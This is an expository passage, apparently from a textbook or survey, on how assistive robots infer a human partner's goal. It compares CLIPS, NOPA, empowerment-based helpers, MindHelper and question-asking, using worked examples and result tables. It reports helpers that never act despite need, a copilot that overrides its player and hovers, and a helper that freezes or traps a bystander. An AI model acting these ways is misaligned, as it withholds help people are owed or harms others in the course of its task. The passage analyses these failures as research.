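Fern and colleagues proved that a short-sighted helper can't do very badly on tasks like the doorman's, in which wrong help does no damage. At each turn, the helper offers the help that the partner is most likely to accept, given the goals it hasn't ruled out. Whenever the partner turns down an offer, the goals still possible afterwards have at most half the total probability of those that were possible before. With eight equally likely goals, the helper can therefore make at most three bad offers. In general, the expected number of bad offers is at most the entropy of the goal probabilities in bits.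 They have no such guarantee for tasks in which a mistake sets the partner back, which include most kitchen tasks.

### CLIPS and what the partner says

Partners also give instructions, though often vague ones. CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, is the helper that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built to combine instructions with actions. It works as follows:

1. For each possible goal, a planning program works out how the partner and helper could reach it together. CLIPS assumes that the partner has such a joint plan in mind and is carrying out their own part of it.
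2. CLIPS raises the probability of goals whose plans make the partner's actions sensible, using the exp(−βQ) formula explained earlier.
3. If the partner speaks, CLIPS lists the commands that somebody with each plan might want to give. A language model estimates how likely each command is to come out as the words the partner used, and CLIPS adjusts the probabilities again.
4. CLIPS takes the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over all the goals.

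In one VirtualHome problem, the partner puts three plates on the table and then asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. A plan to set the table for three explains both the plates and the request, so CLIPS brings three of each.

The last step uses the same averaging shortcut as Fern and colleagues. It treats the goal as known from the next step on, so the helper has no reason to ask a question.

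Step 2 uses only the partner's actions because a helper shouldn't treat its own inaction as a clue to the goal. That mistake gets worse the longer the helper waits. Suppose a table for three and a table for one are equally likely goals at first. The joint plan for three would keep the helper busy, so it would stand still at any given step with a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.8 under the plan for one, which would give it little to do. After standing still for three steps, a helper that counted this as evidence would favour the table for one by 64 to 1 and see even less reason to move.

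#### Results in VirtualHome and the grid world

The VirtualHome test had 25 problems with 6 or 12 possible goals each, covering table setting, food preparation and drinks. The other test used 30 problems from Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle in which the partner wants one of four gems and coloured keys open doors of the same colour. In both, a simulated partner took some actions and gave an instruction before the helper joined in. The table shows the average probability each helper assigned to the true goal at that point, and the length of the joint plan relative to the plan with CLIPS.

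| Helper uses | True goal, VirtualHome | Plan length, VirtualHome | True goal, grid | Plan length, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| The literal instruction | n/a | 1.48 | n/a | 1.55 |

In VirtualHome, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.63, yet 87% of the help it chose was among the best available. A helper can be right to fetch a fork even if it is unsure whether its partner is setting the table for two or three, since both need forks.

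Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the grid problems. CLIPS chose the right keys and doors more often than the average person, with a precision of 0.97 against 0.83. However, every test of how much CLIPS helped used a simulated partner, and the sets of goals were small compared with the 661 in Online Watch-And-Help.

In these main tests, the helper stopped updating its belief after the instruction, but in further runs it kept updating while it helped. The relative plan length of the helper that used only actions then fell sharply, from 1.30 to 1.03 in VirtualHome and from 1.68 to 1.15 in the grid, because the partner's next few moves gave it much of the information that the instruction would have provided. CLIPS gained little from the extra watching. Its average plan in VirtualHome became 12% longer, because in one problem the helper and partner kept reacting to each other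 without making progress.

#### The door that serves two goals

In one grid problem, the partner asks the helper to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS assigns the highest probability to the blue gem as the partner's goal, though the green gem is also possible. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, while Door 3 leads to both gems. Keys work only once, so if the helper unlocks Door 2, the partner can no longer reach the green gem.

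Suppose the blue gem has a probability of 0.7 and the green one 0.3. Reaching the blue gem takes 10 steps through Door 2, reaching either gem takes 14 through Door 3, and being shut out counts as 100 steps. These numbers are made up, but the structure is the same. The expected number of steps is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 for Door 2 and 14 for Door 3, whatever the partner wants. The averaging in step 4 therefore favors Door 3, which CLIPS also chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a helper that drew one goal at random from the same belief and did whatever was best for that goal. That helper unlocked Door 2 in 66% of runs.

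### When the belief, the harm or the partner differs from the model

All these calculations assume that the helper's probabilities are accurate. In the plate example, acting is worth 50p − 30 steps, so each percentage point of overconfidence overstates the value of acting by half a step. If the helper is right only 60% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.7, acting gains nothing on average, and if it is right only 50% of the time, acting loses an average of 5 steps.

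Overconfidence also makes a helper stop watching too soon. Suppose it assigns the kitchen table a probability of 0.95 when 0.7 would be accurate, and the partner will reveal the table in 5 steps. The helper estimates that acting is worth 17.5 steps and waiting 15, so it acts. Acting is really worth 5 steps, 10 fewer than waiting.

CLIPS had one failure of this kind in the grid world. The partner took a roundabout route, and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently took the wrong actions. The helper that drew a goal at random sometimes got this case right by luck, though it did worse overall. The failure shows that averaging over goals protects the partner only if the true goal still has a reasonable share of the probability.

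The harm is usually harder to estimate than the probability. If putting plates on the wrong table actually wastes 60 steps instead of 30, the break-even probability is 0.75, and acting at 0.7 loses 4 steps on average. According to Patel and Chernova, an action's burden on the user includes the physical effort, how much they mind doing it, the bother of dealing with the robot and the disturbance when it gets in the way. They found that earlier work captured only some of these, and their own tests treated all actions as equally burdensome.

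The formula uses only the average harm of a mistake, so a designer doesn't need to know the exact harm of each one. If a misplaced plate wastes 10 steps four times out of five and 110 steps the fifth time, the average is still 30 and the break-even probability is still 0.6. But more than two thirds of that average comes from the rare bad case, which a short trial could easily miss. The helper can also learn about costs from its partner. In the grid world, CLIPS evaluated four possible sets of costs alongside the goals, in case the partner preferred to leave more of the work to the robot. LookOut let users set the values of the outcomes or choose a threshold directly.

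Partners also change what they do once a helper is around. Fern and colleagues assume that the partner ignores the helper, but some of their own players changed course to use open doors, while others kept to a fixed path whichever doors were open. In the 2006 results, players with the rollout helper still needed 37% to 54% as many actions as the unassisted optimum.

Patel and Chernova tested the assumption. Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68 when their predictions were checked against fixed records of people's actions. (F1 combines the share of a robot's moves that were right with the share of needed moves it made, and 1 is perfect.) With the simulated user who responded to the robot, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. The compounding mistakes described earlier explain much of the drop. In a real home, good help would also change the partner's plans,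 because someone who no longer has to fetch plates can start on something else.

The value of waiting also depends on how the partner adapts to the helper. The helper uses the partner's past behavior to estimate when a clue will come. But a partner who has learned that the helper usually brings the plates may stop walking to the dishwasher, which was the clue the helper used to recognize table setting. Both could then end up waiting for each other.

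### Partners who act so as to reveal the goal

A helper can also try to bring about a clue instead of waiting for one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that the robot plan ahead to steer the person into situations where their next action will show which goal they have. In the kitchen, the robot could do this by handing the partner the plates, because the partner then has to walk to one of the tables. By the same arithmetic as before, steering that brings the clue forward from step 10 to step 4 is worth 6 steps minus whatever trouble it causes the partner.

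The partner can also take the initiative. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

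A literal robot assumes that the person acts as they would if they were alone. Somebody building the wide shape alone has to put the block at the side. Somebody building the tall shape could put it in either place, so the robot gives each a probability of one half. If the robot's belief in the wide shape was b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the new belief is 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, whatever they choose.

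A person who knows how this robot reasons and wants the tall shape should put their block on top, because nobody building the wide shape would do that. A robot that expects people to reason this way can take a block at the side to mean the wide shape. One move then reveals the goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by signalling.

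The second condition often fails when people set a table. A partner might have to take extra steps to walk over to a table and show that it's the one they mean. The detour could still be worthwhile. If it takes the partner 3 extra steps and the helper learns the table after those 3 steps, the saving is 20 − 3 − 3 = 14 steps, compared with 10 if the helper waits 10 steps for the partner to show it in the normal course of the task. The proof doesn't cover signals that take extra steps, but a partner who expects the helper to understand has a good reason to give one.

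The approach works less well if people don't signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants, so we don't know how often people would signal, but we can work out how often they would need to. Say 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% the tall one, and the robot knows this. A literal robot completes the tall shape every time and is right 80% of the time. If the robot instead expects signals but everyone acts as if alone, half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side, the robot misreads them, and it is right only 60% of the time. The robot that expects signals does better than the literal one only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape signal it.

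People may not discover the signal by themselves either. If a literal robot already leans strongly towards the tall shape, somebody who wants that shape will nearly always get it wherever they put the block. They therefore gain little by choosing the top, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this gain shrinks exponentially as the robot becomes more reliable. A household robot would probably have to explain the convention to its users.

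Averages also leave out what happens to the people the robot misreads. If the robot expects signals, someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can put the block on top next time. But the 20% who want the wide shape will always get the tall one from the literal robot.

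## Choosing help that stays useful if the guess is wrong

So far, the helper in the three-plate example has had to pick a table or wait. It could also carry the plates to the partner, who would then take them to the table they had in mind. The partner still has to walk there, so this saves fewer steps than a correct placement, say 8 instead of 20, but it saves those 8 whichever table the partner wants. If the helper believes with probability 0.7 that the partner wants the kitchen table, putting the plates there saves only 5 steps on average, so it should hand them to the partner instead.

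Cautious help means help that is useful under several possible goals or easy to reverse. It doesn't always beat a guess:

| Belief in the kitchen table | Steps gained by placing the plates there | Steps gained by handing them over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.76 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 8 |

If the safe option saves S steps and takes the helper no extra effort, guessing is better only when the helper's belief in its guess is above (H + S) ÷ (B + H). Being able to hand the plates over therefore raises the belief needed for guessing from 0.6 to 0.76. It also makes waiting less attractive, because waiting k steps for a clue that will settle the question leaves a saving of only 20 − k. If the clue is more than 12 steps away, the helper should hand the plates over now.

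Being able to undo a mistake makes H smaller. Suppose the helper puts the plates on the kitchen table, keeps watching, and moves them itself as soon as the partner heads for the coffee table. If a wrong guess then costs the partner only 5 steps instead of 30, a guess with a 0.7 chance of being right is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5 steps, which is better than handing the plates over. But the helper has to notice that it was wrong. The helper that kept taking the wine glass to the dishwasher could have left it on the table at any time, but its belief never changed.

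The helper can also use the time before a clue arrives to fetch the plates from the cabinet, which is the same job for either table. If fetching takes 6 steps and the clue comes after 5, the helper still gets the whole saving of 20, while a helper that stood still would get 15. If the clue comes after 10 steps, the helper that fetched the plates saves 16 and the one that stood still saves 10. If no clue comes, the helper can still hand the plates over. The risk is that the partner walks to the cabinet for plates the helper is already holding. The helper built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a similar choice when it unlocked the door that led to both gems.

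### How NOPA finds useful subgoals

NOPA, short for Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance, looks for this kind of help in a simulated home. Puig and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. A neural network proposes 20 goals. Its only input is how the home looked at the start and how it looks now.
2. For each goal, a planning program predicts what the partner will do over the next 15 steps.
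3. When the partner acts, NOPA discards every goal whose predicted path doesn't include that action. If no goals are left, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes another 20.
4. NOPA scores the subgoals that these goals and paths suggest, takes one step towards the best of them, and then scores them again.

The network learned from episodes in which the partner worked alone. Puig and colleagues left out the order of events because a helper's own moves would produce sequences unlike any in the training data.

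NOPA estimates the probability of a placement as the share of the remaining goals that include it. If 14 of 20 goals have plates on the kitchen table, that placement has a probability of 0.7. Discarding goals this way is cruder than the Bayesian update described earlier, because one detour by the partner can remove the true goal, though the network can propose it again in the next batch. The probabilities also become coarser as goals drop out. With four goals left, they can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

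The predicted paths make cautious help possible. If half the goals have the plates on the kitchen table and half on the coffee table, neither placement has a probability above 0.5. But on every path the partner picks up a plate first, so "a plate in the partner's hand" has a probability of 1. A helper that looked only at final goals would miss this shared step. In Puig and colleagues' example, the partner has taken two forks and the robot can't tell which table they are for, so it hands over two plates.

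The same counting works for quantities. Suppose 5 of the 20 goals need one plate, 5 need two and 10 need three. The probability that the first plate is needed is 1, the second 0.75 and the third 0.5. The helper can start with the first plate, which is certain to be needed, and decide about the third after seeing more.

NOPA also includes the home's starting arrangement among its subgoals, so the helper can put things back. In one episode, the helper was holding a fork when the partner put another on the table. The helper inferred that the partner needed no more forks and put its fork back.

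### The score for each subgoal

NOPA compares subgoals using this formula:

V = w₁ × p × max(partner's steps − helper's steps, 0) − w₂ × helper's steps − w₃ × added changes

Here p is the probability that the partner needs the subgoal. "Partner's steps" is how long the partner would take to reach it alone, and "helper's steps" is how long the helper would take. The last term measures how much further the home would be from its starting state. Puig and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 1 and 5.

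Suppose the partner would take 30 steps to get a plate onto the kitchen table, the helper would take 10, and this adds one change to the home. The score is then

V = p × (30 − 10) − 10 − 5 = 20p − 15

Leaving an object where it started scores zero, so the helper should move the plate only if p is greater than 0.75.

The 30 steps are just for illustration, because NOPA's own estimates come in two kinds. If a subgoal appears on one of the predicted paths, NOPA uses the earliest step at which it appears, which is at most 15. If it appears only in a final goal, NOPA assumes that the partner would take 100 steps. The break-even probability is very different in the two cases:

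| Partner's steps | Helper's steps | Break-even probability with one added change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (illustration) | 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 (only in a final goal) | 10 | 0.17 |
| 15 (on a predicted path) | 10 | None, even a certain subgoal scores below zero |
| 15 (on a predicted path) | 4 | 0.82 |

The helper therefore leaves alone most things the partner is about to do, which avoids duplicated work, but it can be quite bold about things further off. One hundred steps is a generous figure for one object, since people in the later trial by Zhang and colleagues finished whole tasks alone in 47 to 114 steps.

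Taken literally, the formula also puts handovers at a disadvantage. A plate in the partner's hand can only be a step along a path, so its score can never be above 15. Putting the plate on a table with probability 0.5 scores 0.5 × 90 − 15 = 30 if the partner isn't likely to get there within 15 steps. A handover more easily outscores the alternatives when the partner is also close to placing the object. Puig and colleagues illustrate a handover in which the helper gives an apple to a partner standing right next to the fridge.

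The score has no separate term for the time the partner loses after wrong help. In the notation used earlier, NOPA has a B and a c but no H. The penalty of 5 for each change isn't a substitute, because putting a plate on the right table changes the home just as much as putting it on the wrong one. If a wrong placement also costs the partner 30 steps, the score in the first example should be

20p − 30(1 − p) − 15 = 50p − 45

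and the break-even probability rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Between those two values, NOPA would act when it should leave the plate alone. It also can't distinguish a mistake that takes the partner 3 steps to put right from one that takes 60, provided that both move one object. A designer could estimate the missing cost with the planner NOPA already uses, by placing the object wrongly in simulation and counting the extra steps the partner then needs.

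The weights also limit how often the helper tidies up. If putting back a fork removes one change, it is worth 5 points minus 1 for each step it takes. The helper will therefore return the fork only if its place is fewer than 5 steps away.

### NOPA's results

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 episodes of Online Watch-And-Help, running each three times, in two apartments that were not in the training data. A helper that knew the true goal had an average speedup of 1.29, meaning the partner was 2.29 times as fast with it as alone. A task that took the partner 100 steps alone would take about 44 with this helper. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that had to infer the goal.

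One helper tested against NOPA used the same neural network but planned only for the most likely goal at each step. NOPA did better, and its lead was larger when the network was trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000. This fits the case for cautious help, since considering several goals matters most when the best guess is often wrong. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the single-guess helper also lacked NOPA's check against the partner's actions.

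A fairer baseline used NOPA's full goal inference, made a plan for each goal, and took the most common first action. It also did worse than NOPA. This vote ignores how much time each action would save, and it considers only plans for reaching final goals, so it can't select handing something over.

Puig and colleagues also removed parts of NOPA one at a time. Without the check against the partner's actions, the helper took much longer to form an accurate belief, and the speedup fell significantly. Replacing the network's proposals with goals drawn uniformly from all possible goals made the inference much worse.

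Setting the weight on added changes to zero barely changed the speedup, but it caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home. A zero weight removes both the penalty for new changes and the reward for putting things back, so we can't tell which matters more. Speedup also captures little of the mess, because a fork left on the wrong counter hardly delays a simulated partner who has finished with forks, even though a person has to put it away afterwards.

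Ten people who had not seen the system before then took the partner's role, in 40 trials based on 10 of the test episodes. In each trial, the person worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the single-guess helper or a helper with a random goal. The ranking was the same as with the simulated partner. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between people and the simulated partner (p = 0.40), but with only 10 episodes and about 10 trials per condition, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

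These results are from 2023, and the network that proposed the goals is old by current standards, but Zhang and colleagues still used the planner in 2026, with language models proposing the goals. Their speedups aren't comparable with the 1.29, because the test episodes were different and the 1.29 came from a helper that already knew the goal.

### Helping without guessing a goal

NOPA still has to propose goals, and it can go wrong if the true one is missing. A more radical approach is to leave goals out and keep as many options open for the partner as possible. The usual measure of this is empowerment, which is how much control a person's actions give them over what happens next. *AvE* defines it as

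E(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the person's next few actions tells you about the state they lead to. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose those actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can reach 8 places has an empowerment of 3 bits, and someone who can't leave the place they are in has 0.

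A robot can sometimes empower a person as much by opening a few doors as by opening all of them. In an example from *AvE*, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. The robot can give the person access to everything they could reach by opening one of those two and the remaining door. It doesn't have to know where the person is going, so it can't shut them out by guessing wrongly.

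*AvE* tested this in a grid where a helper could move the heavy blocks surrounding a simulated person. Some helpers inferred the person's goal from a list of two squares, which might not include the right one. Others treated every square as a possible goal. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Helper | Person starts in the centre | Person starts in a corner |
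|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two squares, true goal included | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Infers the goal from two squares, true goal missing | 55%, 3.30 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 4.80 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.10 steps |

Inferring the goal was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise it could fail completely, because the helper sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it without moving, so the helper had nothing more to learn from. A helper that maximized empowerment would have moved the block away, so the researchers suggest combining the two methods.

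A misplaced plate doesn't trap the partner, who can carry it to the other table. That also shows the helper where the plates should go. The grid results therefore support empowerment most strongly for tasks where the partner can't undo the helper's mistakes, such as locking a door, and less strongly for setting a table.

Ignoring goals altogether can make help less useful even when it works. In the three-plate example, a helper that cared only about keeping both tables available would hand the plates over whether it put the probability that the kitchen table is the goal at 0.5 or 0.99. At 0.99, putting the plates on the kitchen table is worth 19.5 steps, 11.5 more than handing them over.

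#### Tests with people and in a cooking game

In *AvE*, 20 people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site. A software copilot that wasn't given the site's location adjusted their controls. The players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, and 17% without it. For speed, the bonus used a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the final positions varied in 10 random simulations. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which could prevent the craft from landing at all.

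Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed a version for more complicated settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their version measures how much the person's actions influence the future given what they tend to do, instead of everything they could do. They tested it in Overcooked, a game about preparing dishes in a shared kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table shows the average scores.

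| Kitchen layout | New method | Inferring what the partner wants | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, while the method from *AvE* did no better than random actions and sometimes much worse. In the cramped room, even a helper that inferred what its partner wanted did worse than one that acted at random. A poor guess can do more harm in a tight space, though the result may also reflect the particular inference method the researchers used. They did not test any of the helpers with real people.

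Myers and colleagues also proved that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, every state can eventually occur, and the helper looks far enough ahead. The first assumption fits a kitchen poorly, because it gives the same weight to wanting plates on the table as to wanting them in the bath, which people almost never do.

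Some goals also involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. Similarly, someone who bakes a cake can no longer use the eggs for an omelette, so a helper that protects every option would have a reason to stop them from baking it.

#### Empowerment in NOPA's test

Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with an empowerment helper. At every step, this helper drew 20 goals at random, predicted a path to each, and worked on the most common intermediate subgoal, rather than calculating empowerment as defined above. Its speedup was low, and they concluded that effective help in a home requires inferring the goal as the task unfolds.

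That is a reasonable but harsh test of goal-free help. If the helper drew goals evenly from the 661 possible ones, about 19 in 20 would involve loading the dishwasher or stocking the fridge, so it would keep preparing for those chores while the partner set the table. The result is good evidence against ignoring what the partner is doing, but weaker evidence about a helper that uses its belief for most decisions and checks empowerment only before doing something the partner can't undo.

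### Other people can lose options too

Help that suits the partner can still hinder someone else. A robot that clears the hallway for its partner might stack the chairs in front of another resident's door. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated 5-by-5 grids containing a user, a bystander, a helper and some boxes. The helper learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective accounted for the bystander.

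The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment when the helper was trained with its empowerment when the helper acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of helper abilities. The figures show the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained helper.

| What the helper could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
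|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The helpers in the first two rows are the most like a household robot, which has a body and can move only what it can reach. In those rows, the difference between the objectives was not significant, so a designer can't rely on empowerment to protect other people in the home. The much larger difference in the last row depends on the helper's power to freeze a person. Yang and colleagues suggest that the helper serving an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment helper already assumed the bystander would move randomly when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

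The bystander lost options in several ways. One helper pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another rearranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stopped in the middle of it. In a third case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the helper didn't move it.

Leaving somebody trapped counts against the helper here because a helper that acts at random would sometimes move the box by accident. The trapped bystander was no worse off than with no helper at all, so the percentages mix harm with missed chances to help. They also come from small grids where the user starts boxed in, so they aren't estimates for real homes.

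Yang and colleagues also trained the helper to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much weight the bystander gets, and in a home with several residents the helper would also need information about what each of them can do.

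### Stepping in only when the partner is stuck

Another way to be cautious is to help only when something is blocking the partner's progress. *MindHelper* applies this rule to false beliefs and to unmet needs, such as a step that a child or somebody in a wheelchair can't do alone. In its main example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot knows that the apple is in the fridge, but stays silent as long as the mistake doesn't affect what he is doing. Once he has looked for the apple and failed to find it, the robot brings it to him.

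The rule avoids many of the mistakes in earlier sections, because a partner who is stuck has shown that they need help and roughly what kind. But it also means that some help comes later than it could. Suppose David would waste 10 steps searching if he wanted the apple, and hearing about it would take attention worth 2 steps whether he wanted it or not. Telling him in advance is then worthwhile if the chance that he wants the apple is above 0.2. Waiting until he is stuck makes more sense when that chance is small or when interruptions take more of his attention.

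The same rule would save nothing in the three-plate example, because a partner who can carry the plates isn't blocked. The helper would give up the 8 steps it could save by handing them over. *Smart Help* (2024), an earlier project on household help for vulnerable people, has the helper estimate both what its partner wants and what they can do, and look for the bottleneck in the task. Its tests measure how essential the help was. Under this approach, the helper would have a stronger reason to help with plates on a high shelf if its partner couldn't reach them.

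*MindHelper* also shows that measuring caution requires care. Its tests counted how often a robot stepped in at the right time when somebody needed help, and how often it stayed silent for a whole episode when nobody did.

| Model | Stepped in on time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 99.96% | 49.98% |
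| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% |

OneThinker, a model for reasoning about video, has a perfect score for silence because it never acted. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed silent throughout 98.86% of episodes. The average of the two scores doesn't show this problem clearly, since a robot that never acts would score 50%.

MindClaw, the researchers' system, keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. At each moment it chooses between updating these records, working out whether somebody is stuck, acting, and doing nothing. It completed 14.36% of tasks, but none when the researchers removed the record of people's beliefs. Even the full system's completion rate is low, and it missed nearly two thirds of the occasions when somebody needed help. GPT-5.4 completed 3.80% of the tasks, but OpenAI has since released stronger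 models.

### When caution amounts to no help

A serious objection to cautious help is that a helper can avoid nearly every mistake by being useless, and the silent robots in *MindHelper* and the hovering copilot in *AvE* support it. Suppose the partner sets a table on ten evenings, and each time the helper gives the kitchen table an accurate probability of 0.9. Placing the plates there saves 20 steps on each of the nine evenings when the guess is right and adds 30 on the one when it is wrong, for a total saving of 150. Always handing the plates to the partner saves 80 steps, and doing nothing saves none. The helper that always hands them over makes no mistakes, but its partner takes 70 more steps than with the helper that guesses wrong once.

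With an accurate probability of 0.7, handing the plates over is better. It still saves 80 steps over the ten evenings, while placing them saves 7 × 20 − 3 × 30 = 50. So the objection is right about helpers that always choose the cautious option. It is much weaker against a helper that compares the options each time and stops choosing the cautious one once its belief is high enough.

Raising the penalty for changing the home is a poor way to prevent wrong guesses. In the NOPA example with 30 steps for the partner and 10 for the helper, raising the penalty for each change from 5 to 10 gives a score of 20p − 20. This is never above zero, so the helper would leave the plate alone even if it were certain where the plate should go. A penalty for the partner's lost time, −30(1 − p), disappears as p approaches 1, so it holds the helper back only when it is unsure. The penalty for changes is still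 useful for keeping the home tidy.

Staying out of the way is easier to defend when mistakes are usually severe. Mistakes were severe in Patel and Chernova's simulated homes, where wrong moves compounded, but not in Fern and colleagues' kitchen game, where acting sooner helped. A designer who doesn't know which case applies could start with handovers and other help that is easy to reverse, then let the helper place more objects as its probabilities prove accurate.

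A cautious option like handing over the plates saves 8 steps only if the partner has a free hand and doesn't mind the interruption. If taking the plates delays the partner by 4 steps, the saving falls to 4, and putting the plates on the kitchen table at a belief of 0.7 becomes the better choice again. If the partner is carrying a hot pan, the helper can't hand them anything. It can still fetch the plates and hold them ready, but if no clue is coming, it will have to guess, put them back or ask.

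## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

In the three-plate example, the helper could also ask "Which table?" before moving anything. Suppose asking uses up the equivalent of 4 steps, counting the partner's time to listen and reply and the delay to the plates. If the partner always answers correctly, the helper puts the plates on the right table and saves 20 steps, or 16 after subtracting the 4 for asking. Without asking, the best it can do is hand the plates over, which saves 8 steps, so it should ask.

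The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. For a question, it is

Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

In the example this is 20 − 8 = 12 steps, so the question is worth asking at any cost below 12. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the name for the first part alone, which is 20 here. Their helper then subtracts the question's cost and compares the result with acting at once, so it makes the same decision.)

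The gain comes entirely from choosing different actions after different answers. If the helper would do the same thing whatever the partner said, the two parts are equal and the question is worth nothing.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that the value of information can't be negative, because a helper can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Their proof assumes that the helper updates its belief correctly and that the question changes only what the helper knows, so the delay and the interruption have to be counted in the cost.

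### Unreliable answers

People mishear questions, answer while distracted, or say "the usual one". The table shows what asking is worth if the partner answers correctly only some of the time and the helper knows how often.

| Answers that are right | Steps saved before the question's cost | Steps saved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 16 |
| 90% | 15 | 11 |
| 80% | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 10.5 | 6.5 |

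When 90% of answers are right, the helper should follow every answer, which saves an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 steps. At 80% or 70%, it should put the plates on the kitchen table if the partner says "the kitchen", since the answer agrees with what it already believed. If the partner says "the coffee table", the helper should hand the plates over, because its belief in that table rises only to 0.63 at 80% accuracy and 0.50 at 70%. If fewer than about 78% of answers are right, the helper does better to hand the plates over without asking.

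A helper that treats every answer as certain can do worse by asking than by not asking. If only 60% of answers were right, following them would save an average of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0 steps, and asking would still take 4.

### When acting or waiting is better

If asking a question reduces the steps saved by 4, it works like waiting 4 steps for a clue. By the same arithmetic as for waiting, the helper should put the plates down without asking if (1 − p)(B + H) is less than 4, which is true when its belief p is above 0.92. At exactly 0.92, acting and asking both save 16 steps. If only 90% of answers are right, asking is worth less, and the threshold falls to about 0.85.

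Waiting is better than asking if the partner will reveal the table within 3 steps, because the helper then saves at least 17 steps without interrupting anybody. The helper can wait longer if it fetches the plates in the meantime. If fetching takes 6 steps and the question would use only the partner's time, waiting is better when the clue comes within 9 steps.

Usually the helper doesn't know when a clue will come, but it can wait a step and ask later. If there is a chance h that the next step reveals the table, waiting for it and then asking if necessary is worth

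19h + 15(1 − h) = 15 + 4h

This is more than 16 only when h is above 25%. Without the option of asking, 5% was enough, so being able to ask makes long waits much harder to justify.

### Why planners that average over goals never ask

CLIPS and one of Fern and colleagues' shortcuts choose actions by averaging their value over the possible goals, as if the helper will know the goal from the next step on. In the three-plate example, that gives these values:

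| Action | If the goal is the kitchen table | If the goal is the coffee table | Average at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plates on the kitchen table | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Hand them over | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait one step | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Ask "Which table?" | 16 | 16 | 16 |

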